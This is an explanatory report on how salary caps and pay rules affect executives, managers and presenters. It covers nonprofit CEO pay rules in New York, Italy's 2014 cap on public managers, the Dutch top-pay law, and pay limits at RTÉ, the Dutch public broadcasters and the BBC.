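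Chief executives' pay fell by 2 to 3 per cent relative to the comparison groups. For the average chief executive in the sample, who earned $597,000, a 2 per cent cut was about $12,000. Salaries fell by 1.7 per cent, while bonuses and perks, which boards can adjust more easily, fell by 4.8 and 8.8 per cent. Before the law, pay in New York and elsewhere had followed similar trends.

Few executives seem to have left because of the pay limit. Babenko and colleagues could track turnover at the 6,900 organisations that filed electronically, and found that it rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points a year. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, although the margin of error is also consistent with a true rise of about 1.5 points. Pay also fell by about 1.5 per cent for executives who stayed in the same job, so the fall was not just due to boards replacing expensive executives with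 cheaper ones.

After executives' pay was limited, the organisations' donations and grants rose by 3.9 per cent, the number of volunteers by 2.4 per cent and revenue per employee by about 5 per cent. Chief executives reported working 11 minutes more a week.

The evidence on donations is weaker than the evidence on pay. Each organisation has only one total for donations, so there was no comparison group like the deputies. If New York's donors happened to give more for a few years, the increase would look just like an effect of the law. Donations and grants rose by an average of $525,000, which a $12,000 saving on one salary could hardly have produced by itself. Donors may have trusted the boards more, but most of them probably never knew who was present when the boards met.

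These measures are also weak evidence of mission drift. For example, the tenants' charity could raise its revenue per employee by taking on more shopkeepers. The share of spending that went to programmes, which is closer to the mission, did not change. The law also tied chief executives' pay more closely to donations and volunteer numbers, although a pay cap is supposed to weaken that kind of link.

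### Why the tax raised turnover and the process rule did not

Babenko and colleagues explain their results with a model of two kinds of board. An independent board knows whether the year's results came from the chief executive's work or from luck. Donors and regulators see only whether the results were good. A board under her influence wants to pay her as much as it can without making outsiders suspicious, so it credits her with every good year and blames every bad one on luck. With some invented figures, in thousands of dollars, her pay might be:

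| The year's results | Independent board | Board under her influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good, because of her work | 600 | 600 |
| Good, because of luck | 500 | 600 |
| Bad, because of luck | 500 | 500 |
| Bad, because of her work | 300 | 500 |

Suppose an executive's results depend only on luck in half of all years, with good and bad results equally likely. In the other years, hard work brings good results two times in three, and slack work one time in three. An independent board gives her a strong reason to work hard, and she earns $500,000 on average. The other board gives her much less reason to, so she works less but still averages about $542,000.

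In the model, the independent board's offer is enough to keep her. The extra $42,000 comes from her influence over the board. No other employer would match it, so she would have no better job to go to if she lost that money.

Section 4960 taxes pay above $1 million, whatever the reason for it. Suppose two hospital directors each earn $1.5 million. One would stay for $1.3 million. The other has an offer from a private hospital chain and would leave if her pay fell below $1.45 million. If the directors take no part in setting their own pay, their boards can cut the first director's pay and, if they know about the offer, leave the second's alone. The tax is the same for both directors, and if the boards cut pay to cover its full cost, the second director leaves. A hard cap at $1.4 million would also make her leave, and her board could not choose to absorb the cost to keep her.

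One of Babenko and colleagues' results supports this explanation. In the quarter of nonprofits that earned the largest share of their income from fees, chief executives' pay fell by about 5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the rest. Companies are probably most interested in hiring executives from these business-like organisations. If these executives had been paid only what companies would offer, keeping them out of the discussion should not have reduced their pay so much.

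But the two studies also cover different people. Half the chief executives in the New York study's national sample earned $350,000 or less, while section 4960 affects only people paid over $1 million, who may have better alternatives. The way each rule works could matter too. Section 4960 creates a tax bill that somebody has to pay, whereas a New York board could quietly give a smaller raise. Some of the extra departures under section 4960 may therefore have resulted from disputes over who should bear the tax rather than from better offers.

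### Chief executives who took cuts when wages rose

Some executives seem to accept lower pay without a rule requiring it. In *The Effect of State Minimum Wage Increases on CEO Compensation*, Balsam, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to CEO pay at nonprofits when their state raised the minimum wage. After such an increase, a care charity with many low-paid workers has to raise more money or cut other costs, such as its director's salary.

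The study covered 119,167 organisations with at least ten employees between 2010 and 2018, according to The NonProfit Times. Where the minimum wage rose, chief executives' salaries fell by 2.6 per cent relative to those elsewhere, and their total cash pay by 2.9 per cent. The cuts were larger at organisations that relied heavily on labour or had little money to spare. They were also larger in counties that were more religious or had stronger community ties, where the researchers expected executives to be more committed. Chief executives of for-profit companies took no such cuts.

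Balsam, Mao and colleagues see this as evidence of labour donation, the idea that people accept less pay because they believe in an organisation's mission. Their evidence also fits other explanations. Mao points out that companies can raise their prices when wages go up, so they have less need to cut anyone's pay. A nonprofit board that is short of money might cut a director's salary against her wishes, and she might stay because she has no better offer. The finding about religious counties is harder to explain this way, but it describes the director's neighbours, not the director herself, and such counties may also have fewer other jobs for executives.

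Saitgalina, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Serving Others at the Expense of Self*, found that trade and professional associations whose chief executives earned less than their peers tended to perform better, both financially and on other measures. The chief executives had access to data on what their peers earned, so Saitgalina and colleagues interpret low pay as a deliberate sacrifice that encourages everyone else. But this is only a correlation, and a badly run association may have to pay more to attract a chief executive.

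Even if the minimum-wage cuts were true donations, they don't show that executives would accept a cap as calmly. A 2.6 per cent cut to a $200,000 salary is $5,200, and the executive can see that it helps to pay the charity's care workers. A cap can cut her pay by far more, and she may not think the savings are put to good use.

### Is the nonprofit pay gap a donation of labour?

If nonprofit staff in general donate part of their labour, they should earn less than they could elsewhere. Nonprofit Quarterly's *We nonprofit types are underpaid* cites older raw government figures in which the median nonprofit lawyer earned $86,068, 43 per cent less than the $150,345 at larger private employers. Among small organisations the gap was only 5 per cent ($78,499 against $82,616). A lawyer at the tenants' charity has therefore given up much more pay if a large commercial firm would have hired her than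 if her alternative was a small practice.

A fair comparison of nonprofit and for-profit pay has to account for differences between workers as well as jobs. Preston (2017) reports in *Nonprofit Wages* that nonprofit workers are older and better educated than for-profit workers. Men at nonprofits earned less than men with similar characteristics at for-profit employers, but women did not. Among people who moved between the two sectors, neither men nor women earned substantially less at nonprofits.

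A 2001 study by Leete, described in *Donative labor effect of the nonprofit pay*, similarly found that nonprofits paid more than for-profit employers in some industries and occupations and less in others, with an average difference close to zero. The penalty of about 1 per cent in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move* is also small, and some business-like nonprofits paid more than for-profit employers. One possible reason is that a nonprofit cannot pay a surplus to owners and may share it with staff instead.

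The same research found that nonprofits pay their staff more equally than other employers, so the most skilled people can face a larger pay penalty even when the average penalty is near zero. This agrees with the Californian finding that the gap grows with skill. The penalty is difficult to measure for chief executives. Babenko and colleagues put their average pay at $597,000 in nonprofits and $5.4 million in large public companies, but warn that the companies are much bigger, so running one is a different job.

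The pay gap for nonprofit workers as a whole is small, then, so they don't appear to be donating much of their pay. Donation is a more plausible explanation at classic charities, where the gap is larger, though even there people may accept lower pay in return for shorter hours or a more secure job.

Studies of people who change jobs may also miss the largest donations. A lawyer so committed to defending tenants that she would refuse almost any other job never moves, so researchers don't see what she could have earned elsewhere. Even if they know of an offer she refused, it gives only a minimum for what the mission is worth to her. If she earns $100,000 and refuses $110,000, the mission is worth at least $10,000 to her, but it could be worth $11,000 or $60,000. Pay surveys don't measure this, but a board that plans to cut her pay by $5,000 needs to know it, because the offer she refused would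 then pay $15,000 more than her job.

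## Do public-sector salary caps push good managers into private firms?

New York's rule cost nonprofit chief executives an average of about $12,000 a year, and few seem to have left because of it. Italy's 2014 salary cap cost managers who earned more than the cap an average of about €47,000 a year. Di Porto and colleagues used social security records to track these managers for six years and see who left for private firms.

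### The managers above the Italian cap

Italy already had a salary limit of about €310,000, introduced in 2011 and tied to the salary of a senior judge. In May 2014 the government lowered it to €240,000, arguing that no public manager should earn more than the President of the Republic. The change came as a surprise, so managers had no time to leave in advance.

Only 657 of Italy's 3.2 million public employees earned more than the new limit, and their average pay was €287,000. Two thirds of them worked in traditional public administration, which covers ministries, hospitals, universities and the armed forces. The other 219 worked for state-owned companies, mostly in finance, transport and communications.

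Di Porto and colleagues compared the capped managers with 7,333 managers who earned between €150,000 and €240,000. The lower-paid group was younger on average and included a larger share of women. The researchers therefore paired each capped manager with an uncapped one of the same age and sex, and also matched them on whether they had worked in the private sector before. They found matches for 637 capped managers. Without matching, the cap appears to have made managers 7.5 percentage points more likely to retire. This effect disappears after matching, probably because the capped managers were older.

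By 2020, the capped managers were 7.4 percentage points less likely than their matches to be with their 2014 employer. Among those still employed, they were 5.4 points more likely to work for a private firm, a move that only 1 per cent of the matches had made. Both effects were larger in 2020 than in 2017, probably because managers kept their old pay until their appointments came up for renewal.

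These estimates depend on few people, as only 35 of the 657 managers in the raw figures had moved to a private firm. The effect also varies with the comparison group, falling to 3.2 points if the comparison managers must have earned more than €200,000 and to 3.6 points if each capped manager has two matches. These figures are all unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect may well be smaller than 5 points. The researchers also tested an imaginary cap in 2009 on managers of state-owned companies and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the highest earners were leaving anyway.

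### Why ministries kept most of their managers

The cap made managers of state-owned companies 11.2 percentage points more likely to work for a private firm by 2020. Managers in traditional administration became only 2.8 percentage points more likely to do so, even though they lost about €45,000 a year.

Di Porto and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how well managers' skills transfer to private employers. The finance director of a state railway does much the same work as one at a private haulage firm. Many of the best-paid people in traditional administration work in the courts, in lawmaking or in running public bodies, which have no obvious private equivalent.

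A simple model makes this precise. Let a be a manager's ability and β the amount private employers would pay for each unit of it, which is higher when more of her skills transfer. If the cap is w, she leaves when βa is greater than w. The ability above which managers leave is therefore

a* = w / β.

Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, and private firms would pay a railway manager €3,000 a year per point of ability but a ministry manager only €2,200. Under a cap of €240,000, railway managers with ability above 80 leave. A ministry manager would need ability above 109 to earn more outside, so all ministry managers stay and accept the pay cut.

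The model leaves out commitment to public service, which would raise the level of ability above which managers leave. A railway manager who values public service at €30,000 a year would leave only if her ability were above 90.

Ministry managers may also have stayed because they believed in their work. Di Porto and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason, because the pay cuts were so large. But a strongly committed person would accept a large cut, and employment records don't show whether a judge who stayed had turned down a private offer or never had one. The lack of equivalent private jobs is better evidence for their explanation than the size of the cuts.

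### How past wages stand in for ability

The model also predicts that the ablest managers will leave. To test this, the researchers needed a measure of ability that did not depend on who later left, so they used wages from 2005 to 2013, before the cap. They split each person's wage into parts:

log wage = person effect + employer effect + age and year effects + remainder.

Researchers can separate the first two parts by following people who change jobs. Suppose a manager earns €200,000 at a bank and €160,000 after moving to a railway, and others who make the same move also lose a fifth of their pay. The drop then reflects how much more generously the bank pays everyone than the railway does, and his own score stays the same. If a colleague of the same age at the railway earns €200,000, she scores higher than he does because she earns more from the same employer.

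The table shows how much the cap raised the chance of working for a private firm, in percentage points. It divides the capped managers of state-owned companies into those above and below the median score.

| Capped managers | By 2017 | By 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traditional administration | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| State-owned companies, all | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| State-owned companies, higher ability | 13.8 | 15.4 |
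| State-owned companies, lower ability | 1.5 | 7.4 |

In the first three years, the abler half of managers made nearly all the extra moves. By 2020 some of the less able had probably followed, and the margins of error for the two halves overlap, so the evidence that abler managers were more likely to leave is stronger for the early years. Abler managers also tended to lose more pay, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because ability was only loosely related to the size of the pay cut.

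The study has no such measure for ministries because their wage records begin only in 2014. It shows that few ministry managers left for private firms, but not whether those few were the best.

The managers who moved earned slightly more on average than they had in the public sector before the cap, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Some managers of state-owned companies also began freelancing for other firms. Both findings suggest that these people had real alternatives.

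### What the companies lost and the state saved

The managers whom state-owned companies hired to replace the leavers scored about 10 per cent lower on measured ability. Some of this gap is to be expected under any effective cap, because a company that can offer only €240,000 will struggle to hire someone who already earns more, and high past earnings raise the score. The capped managers who remained in the public sector scored about 2 per cent lower on average than the original group. Neither figure can be converted into an effect on company performance, such as the number of late trains or bad loans.

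The departures may have led managers who earned less than the cap to leave too. Di Porto and colleagues looked at managers and middle managers below the cap who worked in the same company and town as someone above it. By 2020, the abler men among them were about 10 percentage points less likely to be with the same employer than similar men elsewhere. They found no clear effect on women or less able men. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not see who worked together.

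The cap saved little money. Multiplying the average cut by the 657 managers gives about €31 million a year, or €186 million from 2015 to 2020. Di Porto and colleagues put this at about 0.1 per cent of the public wage bill, but that compares six years of savings with one year of wages. The annual saving is closer to 0.02 per cent of the annual wage bill. The true saving was probably somewhat higher, because the calculation omits the lower pay of the managers who replaced those who left, but a cap on so few people could never save much. The government also argued that a public manager should not earn more than the president. That argument does not depend on savings, and voters may accept losing some talent for it.

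### Capped executives in China

Evidence from China is similar. In *Executive Compensation Limits and Executive Turnover*, Nanda and colleagues (2024) studied a government policy that limited executive pay at some firms but not others. More executives left the capped firms voluntarily, and they increasingly went to firms without a cap. In the year before they left, their firms had stronger accounting results and share performance, which the researchers take as a sign of the executives' ability.

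This measure has different weaknesses from the Italian one. A firm can have a good year through luck, and another employer may then hire its chief executive for success she did not cause. Past wages are less sensitive to one lucky year, but they are higher for people who bargain well. Both measures show the better managers leaving, which is more convincing than either result alone.

The capped Chinese firms also lost market value, especially when talented executives left. Nanda and colleagues conclude that pay limits can hurt shareholders. A mission organisation can't use share prices to judge its own losses, but the result suggests that investors thought the departing executives were hard to replace.

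In both countries, the clearest losses were at companies, where managers' skills are most useful to private employers. Hospitals, universities and housing associations are more typical mission organisations, and the Netherlands has capped pay in all three.

### The Dutch law on top pay

The Dutch top-pay law (WNT) took effect in 2013. The interior ministry's *Eindrapport wetsevaluatie WNT 2016-2020* (2020) reports that the law first set the general limit at €228,599, or 130 per cent of a minister's salary, and lowered it to 100 per cent, or €178,000, in 2015. Annual increases had brought it to €201,000 by 2020. The limit covers pension contributions and taxable expenses as well as salary, so a manager who receives either must have a salary below the limit.

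The law applies to directors, supervisory board members and the most senior managers. Their staff may earn more, as long as the organisation publishes the amount. Many sectors have lower limits for smaller organisations. In 2023, the director of the smallest type of housing association could earn up to €104,000, while the largest health insurers could pay up to €314,000. The law also covers the directors of public broadcasters, whose presenters have separate pay rules.

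Organisations mostly seem to obey the limit. In *Maximeren met effect*, Van der Ven, Prins and colleagues (2026) found that 2.1 per cent of top officials earned more than their personal limit in 2019 and 1.1 per cent in 2023. The average excess was about €11,000, and some of it was legal under transitional rules. But these figures cover only organisations that published their pay reports. Only half had published a complete and correct report, and those that published nothing may also have been less careful about the limit.

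The statistics office looked for side effects of the pay cap between 2006 and 2018 and found no rush into uncapped jobs (Detiger, ter Haar and colleagues, 2020, *Potentiële neveneffecten Wet Normering Topinkomens*). The share of directors at capped organisations who changed jobs within a year fell from just over 11 per cent in 2013 to almost 9 per cent in 2017. Moves between capped organisations became rarer, while moves to employers not covered by the law stayed fairly stable.

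The transitional rules are a likely explanation. Directors already in post could keep their old pay for four years and then had three years to come down to the limit, but they lost this protection if they changed jobs. A hospital director on €230,000 who moved to another hospital would have dropped to the new limit at once. The law may therefore have encouraged some directors to stay for a few years. Any departures it caused could have come after the statistics end.

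Detiger and colleagues stress that they can't show what the Dutch law caused, because it covers almost every organisation of the relevant kinds and there are no similar uncapped hospitals or universities to compare with. In Italy, researchers could compare managers affected by the cap with similar managers just below the threshold.

### Vacancies that fill, with fewer candidates

The best evidence on recruitment comes from interviews and a small survey. Sapulete, Spit and colleagues (2020), in *Arbeidsmarkteffecten Wet Normering Topinkomens*, spoke to six executive search firms and carried out seven case studies of organisations that had recently hired a top official. They also received 71 survey responses, 58 of them from people who worked in the private sector.

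Organisations were still filling their vacancies, apparently as quickly as before, and nobody said outright that they were dissatisfied with the person they had hired. But search firms' lists of candidates had become shorter, and several people often dropped off a list because of the pay limit before the organisation heard about them. Some organisations had also asked for less experience or divided a job between more board members. Interviewees described the pool of candidates as large but of lower calibre.

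The difficulties were greatest where private pay was high. Search firms said candidates with specialist knowledge could often earn two or three times as much in a comparable private job. The hardest post to fill was chair of a large teaching hospital, which usually goes to a medical specialist. The firms thought it needed a salary of about €300,000, nearly €100,000 above the limit. The housing case study found no sign that vacancies had become harder to fill, though small associations had more trouble attracting experienced people.

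Directors and the boards that hire them have an interest in a higher limit, so their complaints need checking against other evidence. The statistics office's figures do not support all of them. The share of new directors with previous board experience hardly changed after 2013. The average board shrank from 2.6 members in 2011 to 2.2 in 2018, which does not suggest that organisations in general were dividing the work among more people. Both measures are rough. For example, a director who ran a small care home counts as experienced when she takes over a teaching hospital.

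More people in the survey were put off public jobs by the work than by the pay. Of the 58 from the private sector, 12 would consider a public job and 22 were unsure. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, 57 per cent said the work appealed to them less, and 37 per cent mentioned lower pay. But these overall figures are of little use to a hospital that needs one exceptional person. Only one of the nine people who earned at least €350,000 was willing to consider a move.

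Search firms said the private-sector executives who accepted top public posts were usually older and had often left their last employer with a good severance package, while younger ones still had mortgages and children at university. The limit therefore seems to select people partly by whether they can afford the job rather than by their commitment. In the survey, people who earned less than €201,000 scored slightly higher on public service motivation than those who earned more, the opposite of what Mexico's recruitment experiment found. The survey covered 71 volunteers, mostly men over 50, so it is weak evidence for either view.

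### When subordinates earn more than the director

In three of the seven case studies, someone below board level earned more than a board member. In two of these, the board member had taken a pay cut when promoted from within the organisation. One health-care director told Sapulete and colleagues that she found it hard to judge her staff's requests fairly when she felt underpaid herself.

Some organisations avoid this by holding down other salaries too. In four of the seven cases, the limit on directors' pay had become an informal ceiling for staff the law did not cover. In one of them, staff near that ceiling had left faster as a result. A university voluntarily applied the limit to its professors and said this made it harder to compete with institutions abroad for leading researchers.

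The statistics office found no general increase in staff who earned more than their directors, and the share of organisations with at least one such person had been falling since 2011. This is compatible with the findings of the case studies, which included a teaching hospital and an insurer, where specialists command high pay. The statistics average over all kinds of organisation and leave out many hospital doctors, who are not employees. People interviewed for van der Ven and colleagues' evaluation likewise said that staff earned more than directors mainly in IT, specialist technical work, university research and some medical jobs.

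Capping only directors' pay lets an organisation keep its specialists, but it can make promotion to director a pay cut. Extending the cap to all staff removes that problem but gives specialists with good outside offers a reason to leave.

### People who never apply

Dutch search firms said that top public officials rarely moved to private firms, either before or after the law. But candidates also dropped off the search firms' lists, and a count of departures alone would miss these losses to the public sector.

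Suppose a hospital's search firm finds 12 suitable people, whose quality as directors is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If all 12 are interested and the hospital picks the best, that person will score 92 on average. If six drop out because of the pay and they are no better or worse than the others, the best of the remaining six will score 86 on average. But if the best six drop out, the best remaining candidate will average only 46. The records would show one vacancy and one appointment in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

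The damage therefore depends far more on who drops out than on how many do. The real figure probably lies between these extremes, since pay elsewhere is only a rough guide to how well someone would run a hospital. The hospital may also be better off without some of those who withdraw, because they were interested mainly in the money.

To measure this loss, a researcher would need the search firms' original lists, with a record of why each person withdrew and what each did next. Neither the Dutch nor the Italian study had them. The Italian figures on successors come closest to measuring the loss, because they show that the people who filled the vacancies had lower scores than those who left.

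### Mexico's central bank

Mexico is a better-known but weaker example. A 2018 law barred federal officials from earning more than the president, and Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office that year promising to cut his own salary. The Bank of Mexico challenged the limit in court, and the press reported that experienced staff were leaving.

The Italian results give reason to expect such losses, since commercial banks have plenty of work for economists and financial supervisors. But reports of departures do not show whether the people who left were more capable than those who stayed, or how many would have left anyway under a new government that was changing much else about public employment.

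The Dutch central bank has more room to compete for managers. According to van der Ven and colleagues, the law limits pay only at the top of the organisation, so the bank's collective agreement allows division directors to earn up to 115 per cent of the general limit.

### What decides the size of the loss

How easily managers can transfer their skills to private employers seems to matter most. This explains why the Italian cap's effect on moves to private firms was four times as large in state-owned companies as in traditional administration. It also fits the Dutch evidence, where the same law caused little trouble at a housing association but a good deal at teaching hospitals. The size of the pay cut matters too, but it predicts little on its own, because Italy's ministry managers took large cuts and mostly stayed.

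How easily managers can move to private firms depends on their job as well as their organisation. A hospital's head of IT could work for a bank, while its head of patient complaints probably could not. A single salary cap is therefore more likely to push out the head of IT, even if the two earn the same salary and care equally about patients.

An organisation can get some idea of its risk before it introduces a cap. Among the Italian managers whose pay the cap did not affect, 2.5 per cent of those in state-owned companies had moved to a private firm by 2020, compared with 0.4 per cent in traditional administration. A board could check where its own leavers have gone over the past ten years, job by job. These records may become outdated if private firms start seeking a new skill, and they leave out people who decided against applying. But if the organisation's engineers regularly leave for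 industry, a cap will probably make them leave sooner.

This creates a problem for organisations that want a cap to prevent mission drift. At the tenants' charity, a lawyer who has spent 15 years fighting evictions may have few commercial offers, so a cap would probably not drive her away, but the lawyers who handle shopkeepers' leases could easily join a property firm. As a charity's work becomes more like that of a business, its board may be keener to remove the temptation of money with a cap, but the cap is also likely to drive away more people. Some of those departures might help the charity return to its tenants, as long as it keeps the lawyers it needs to win their cases.

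## Have pay caps cost public broadcasters their presenters?

A well-known radio presenter can do nearly the same job for a commercial station. If the number of people a cap drives away depends on how transferable their skills are, as it seemed to in Italy, public broadcasters should be among the employers hurt most. Ireland and the Netherlands have capped presenters' pay, while Britain has published it. The evidence from all three countries is case histories without comparison groups. Very few presenters earned enough for the rules to affect them, and age, scandal and falling budgets also explain some departures.

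### Ireland's cap at the director general's salary

RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, disclosed in 2023 that since 2017 it had paid the presenter Ryan Tubridy €345,000 more than it had declared. The undeclared money included top-ups from a commercial deal, underwritten by RTÉ, with the carmaker Renault.

RTÉ's new director general, Kevin Bakhurst, announced that no presenter would earn more than his own basic salary of €250,000 once contracts came up for renegotiation. The Irish Times' *Kevin Bakhurst* quotes him as saying that presenters' pay had got "a little bit out of control" and had damaged trust among audiences and politicians. He added that pay no longer comes up as an issue in RTÉ's audience research.

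The cap applies to basic pay. Bakhurst's package came to about €340,000 in 2024, including pension contributions and a car allowance. His basic salary may rise to €300,000 under new government rules, which would presumably raise the cap too.

The table shows leading presenters' earnings in euros. It draws on RTÉ's *Top 10 Highest Paid Presenters on an Earnings Basis for 2024* (2025), which RTÉ later revised to add Derek Mooney, and on The Journal's report of the 2025 list.

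| Presenter | 2024 | 2025 | Departure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Joe Duffy | 351,000 | Not in top seven | Retired, June 2025 |
| Claire Byrne | 280,000 | 280,000 | To Newstalk, October 2025 |
| Patrick Kielty | 257,657 | 266,323 | |
| Miriam O'Callaghan | 246,708 | 244,797 | |
| Brendan O'Connor | 244,099 | 239,988 | |
| Ray D'Arcy | 220,409 | 219,992 | October 2025, no new job announced |
| David McCullagh | Not in top ten | 206,393 | |
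| Derek Mooney | 197,151 | 202,264 | |

Byrne and D'Arcy had contracts for the whole of 2025, so RTÉ paid Byrne €47,000 and D'Arcy €50,000 for the months after they stopped work. Kielty, who hosts the Late Late Show, appears above the cap, but Bakhurst told a parliamentary committee that nobody directly employed was paid more than the director general and that costs such as wardrobe and transport could be added to that. Kielty has since agreed to stay until 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bakhurst says Late Late Show host Kiely's salary is no more than*.

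Only Byrne's departure clearly fits the claim that a cap drives presenters to competitors. Staying would have cost her €30,000 a year, or 11 per cent of her pay, and she left for Newstalk, a commercial talk station. Duffy would have lost €101,000, but he retired after 37 years at RTÉ. D'Arcy already earned less than the cap. The Irish Times' *Ray D’Arcy the latest top earner to leave RTÉ as salary bill* reports that he was "hugely disappointed" with how managers had handled his situation. Tubridy left during the scandal and later joined Virgin Radio in London. RTÉ had also lost its highest earner, Pat Kenny, to Newstalk in 2013, when there was no cap.

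Bakhurst and Byrne disagree about what the cap did. He says RTÉ has had no trouble filling her job or any other, because it still pays enough for "absolute top-class presenters". She told the Sunday Independent that the cap felt as if RTÉ "was wagging its finger at me". She also described an "editorial nervousness" at RTÉ since the scandal, which he denies. Both have reasons to favour their own accounts, since he introduced the cap and she now works for a rival. If her account is right, the cap also made her value the job less, so a cut of €30,000 may have pushed her out when the money alone would not have.

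Bakhurst does accept that pay can be "challenging" and gives the example of RTÉ's chief financial officer, Mari Hurley, who left for a better-paid job.

Many people wanted to leave RTÉ for reasons unrelated to the cap. RTÉ plans to cut up to 400 jobs by 2028, and its current funding deal ends in 2027. According to the record of Dáil Éireann's *Committee of Public Accounts* (2026), 300 staff applied for voluntary redundancy in 2025 and 67 took it. Almost none of them can have earned close to €250,000.

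### Did the listeners leave too?

RTÉ gave Byrne's mid-morning radio programme to David McCullagh. A year later it was one of the two most popular radio programmes in the country, and RTÉ had all of the top ten, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ’s Morning Ireland and Today with David McCullagh most listened to radio* (2026). McCullagh earned about €74,000 less than Byrne in 2025, though he could have held her old job for at most the last two months of that year.

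RadioToday's *JNLR figures for Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Newstalk also added 27,000 weekly listeners, while RTÉ's overall share rose from 28.2 to 28.3 per cent. Even if all 27,000 had left RTÉ Radio 1, they would amount to 2 per cent of its weekly audience of 1,365,000. Casey's *JNLR figures* (2026) reported that RTÉ's mainstays had lost listeners in an earlier survey that summer, while Newstalk had gained them.

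Fahy, writing on Newstalk's own website, credits Byrne's show as one of three behind a record audience (*Newstalk breaks its weekly record with latest JNLR results*). But the station had rearranged its whole schedule, so some of the new listeners may have come for other programmes. The surveys also cover rolling 12-month periods. The latest (October 2025 to September 2026) includes Byrne's last month at RTÉ and the weeks before she started at Newstalk, so it probably understates any switch by listeners.

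RTÉ lost the listeners who followed Byrne to Newstalk, but they can still hear current affairs there. For a public broadcaster whose purpose is to inform people, this is less serious than losing them to a music station.

### The Dutch pay code for presenters

The separate Dutch pay rules for presenters are older than the general law on top pay. NPO, which coordinates the country's public broadcasters, wrote them in 2009 as a code for presenters whose pay depends heavily on the market. In 2012 it extended the code to people who work freelance or through their own companies.

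The code originally allowed NPO's board to let broadcasters pay up to eight presenters more than the maximum. NPO's *Het Beloningskader Presentatoren in de Publieke Omroep 2017* (2017) abolished these exceptions and lowered the maximum to the general limit for directors, then €181,000. Freelancers could receive 10 per cent more because they had no social insurance. Existing contracts stayed valid, but broadcasters had to use membership funds, not programme budgets, for any approved pay above the old maximum of €189,272.

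A broadcaster sets a presenter's pay by scoring them on six criteria, worth up to 15 points in total. The host of a nightly talk show might get 2 points for choosing the subjects, 2 for depth, 3 for appearing daily through a long season, 3 for aiming at a large prime-time audience and 2 for being the face of a channel. The total of 12 would put the host on the top scale, which requires at least 11. If the programme would end without its presenter, that adds only one point. The code's reason is that ratings often dip when a presenter leaves, but the dip is usually temporary or a reason to replace the successor.

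The number of presenters paid above the maximum fell from 17 to zero, according to a 2023 letter from the Dutch media regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media (*Aanbieding KPMG-rapport naleving WNT/BPPO en reactie van het Commissariaat*). Broadcasters therefore brought down the pay they reported, but the drop doesn't show how many of the 17 accepted less and how many left.

Eva Jinek, a prominent presenter who hosted a late-night talk show on the main public channel, announced in September 2019 that she was moving to the commercial broadcaster RTL. Her departure also made an experienced team more expensive to keep, because a producer working for RTL approached editors in public television. The code had no effect on costs behind the camera. Jinek returned to public television a few years later, so the limit did not keep her away permanently.

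### Pay through outside producers

The 2017 code did not cover contracts between a broadcaster and an outside production company. If the company paid the presenter, the broadcaster only had to do its utmost to fulfil the code's purpose. In principle, a presenter could earn the maximum from the broadcaster and more from a producer funded by the same public money.

After press reports and a podcast alleged that this was happening, the regulator hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate the years 2019 to 2021. KPMG's *Onderzoek naleving WNT/BPPO* (2023) found no proven case. The firm received several tips about presenters with extra income, but nobody would substantiate them. The whistleblower declined to cooperate formally, and the producers took part voluntarily. KPMG concluded that it could not establish whether such schemes existed.

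The investigators looked into an email a producer sent in 2019 to the private address of a manager at the broadcaster BNNVARA. The email combined a proposed fee for a presenter with a guarantee that BNNVARA would buy programmes from the producer. BNNVARA said it never carried out the proposal, and the producer said the two parts were separate offers.

KPMG also found less obvious ways around the limit. The presenters of one programme had also devised it, and their combined pay might have exceeded the maximum if converted to a full-time rate. The producer argued that they deserved leeway because they held rights in the idea. In several interviews, people said popular presenters could get the top scale even when they worked less. Some presenters whom a broadcaster listed as full-time also worked elsewhere. A person who receives €201,000 for what is really half a job earns twice the intended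 rate, although no figure in the accounts exceeds the limit.

A briefing to the Dutch media minister, included in the Ministerie van OCW's *Tweede Kamerbrief transparantie uitgaven landelijke publieke omroep* (2024), said that KPMG had found no evasion and that the policy was working. KPMG's report is less reassuring, because its investigators could not test the tips they received and so may have missed evasion. The rules have since become stricter. Leading presenters must now have a direct contract with the broadcaster, and outside producers have signed up to the pay limits.

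The ministry rejected a public register of presenters' pay and programme costs. It argued that a register would invade presenters' privacy, weaken public broadcasters in negotiations with commercial rivals and still fail to reveal deliberately hidden payments.

RTÉ's published lists have the same gap. RTÉ says they leave out what independent production companies pay its presenters for programmes that RTÉ funds. RTÉ spent €47 million on independent productions in 2025 and plans to commission more. Bakhurst has told parliament there are no side deals, and there is no evidence that presenters have used this route to get around the cap.

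### Disclosure and departures at the BBC

The BBC has no fixed limit on presenters' pay, but its 2017 royal charter required it to name everyone it paid more than £150,000 a year from the licence fee. Chris Evans topped the first list, published in July 2017, with at least £2.2 million. The list also showed how much more the leading men earned than the leading women. Within months, six male news presenters agreed to pay cuts. The football presenter Gary Lineker took a pay cut of about 23 per cent in 2020.

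Some well-known presenters moved to commercial radio in the following years. Evans went to Virgin Radio, Eddie Mair and Andrew Marr to LBC, and Emily Maitlis and Jon Sopel to LBC's owner, Global. Ken Bruce left Radio 2 for Greatest Hits Radio in 2023. Pay was not the only attraction. Marr said he wanted to get his own voice back, which the BBC's impartiality rules would have prevented however much it paid him.

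Bruce's move is the best sign that listeners can follow a presenter. In the first official audience survey after he left, Radio 2 had lost about a million weekly listeners, while his new station had gained many. Radio 2 was changing its music and other presenters around the same time, so his departure may not explain the whole loss.

The BBC's disclosure also omits fees from independent producers and from its own commercial production arm, BBC Studios. A presenter whose programme moves to one of these companies can drop off the list without taking a pay cut, so the list is a poor guide to whether publishing pay has lowered it.

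### Was RTÉ bidding against itself?

The Irish Examiner's *RTÉ 'bidding against itself' on top earners' fees, chairwoman says* reports that Siún Ní Raghallaigh, then RTÉ's chairwoman, told a parliamentary committee that the broadcaster was "bidding against itself" for its highest earners. For example, if a presenter earned €350,000 at RTÉ and no other employer would pay her more than €220,000, RTÉ could cut her pay to €250,000 and keep her, because it would still be paying more than any rival would.

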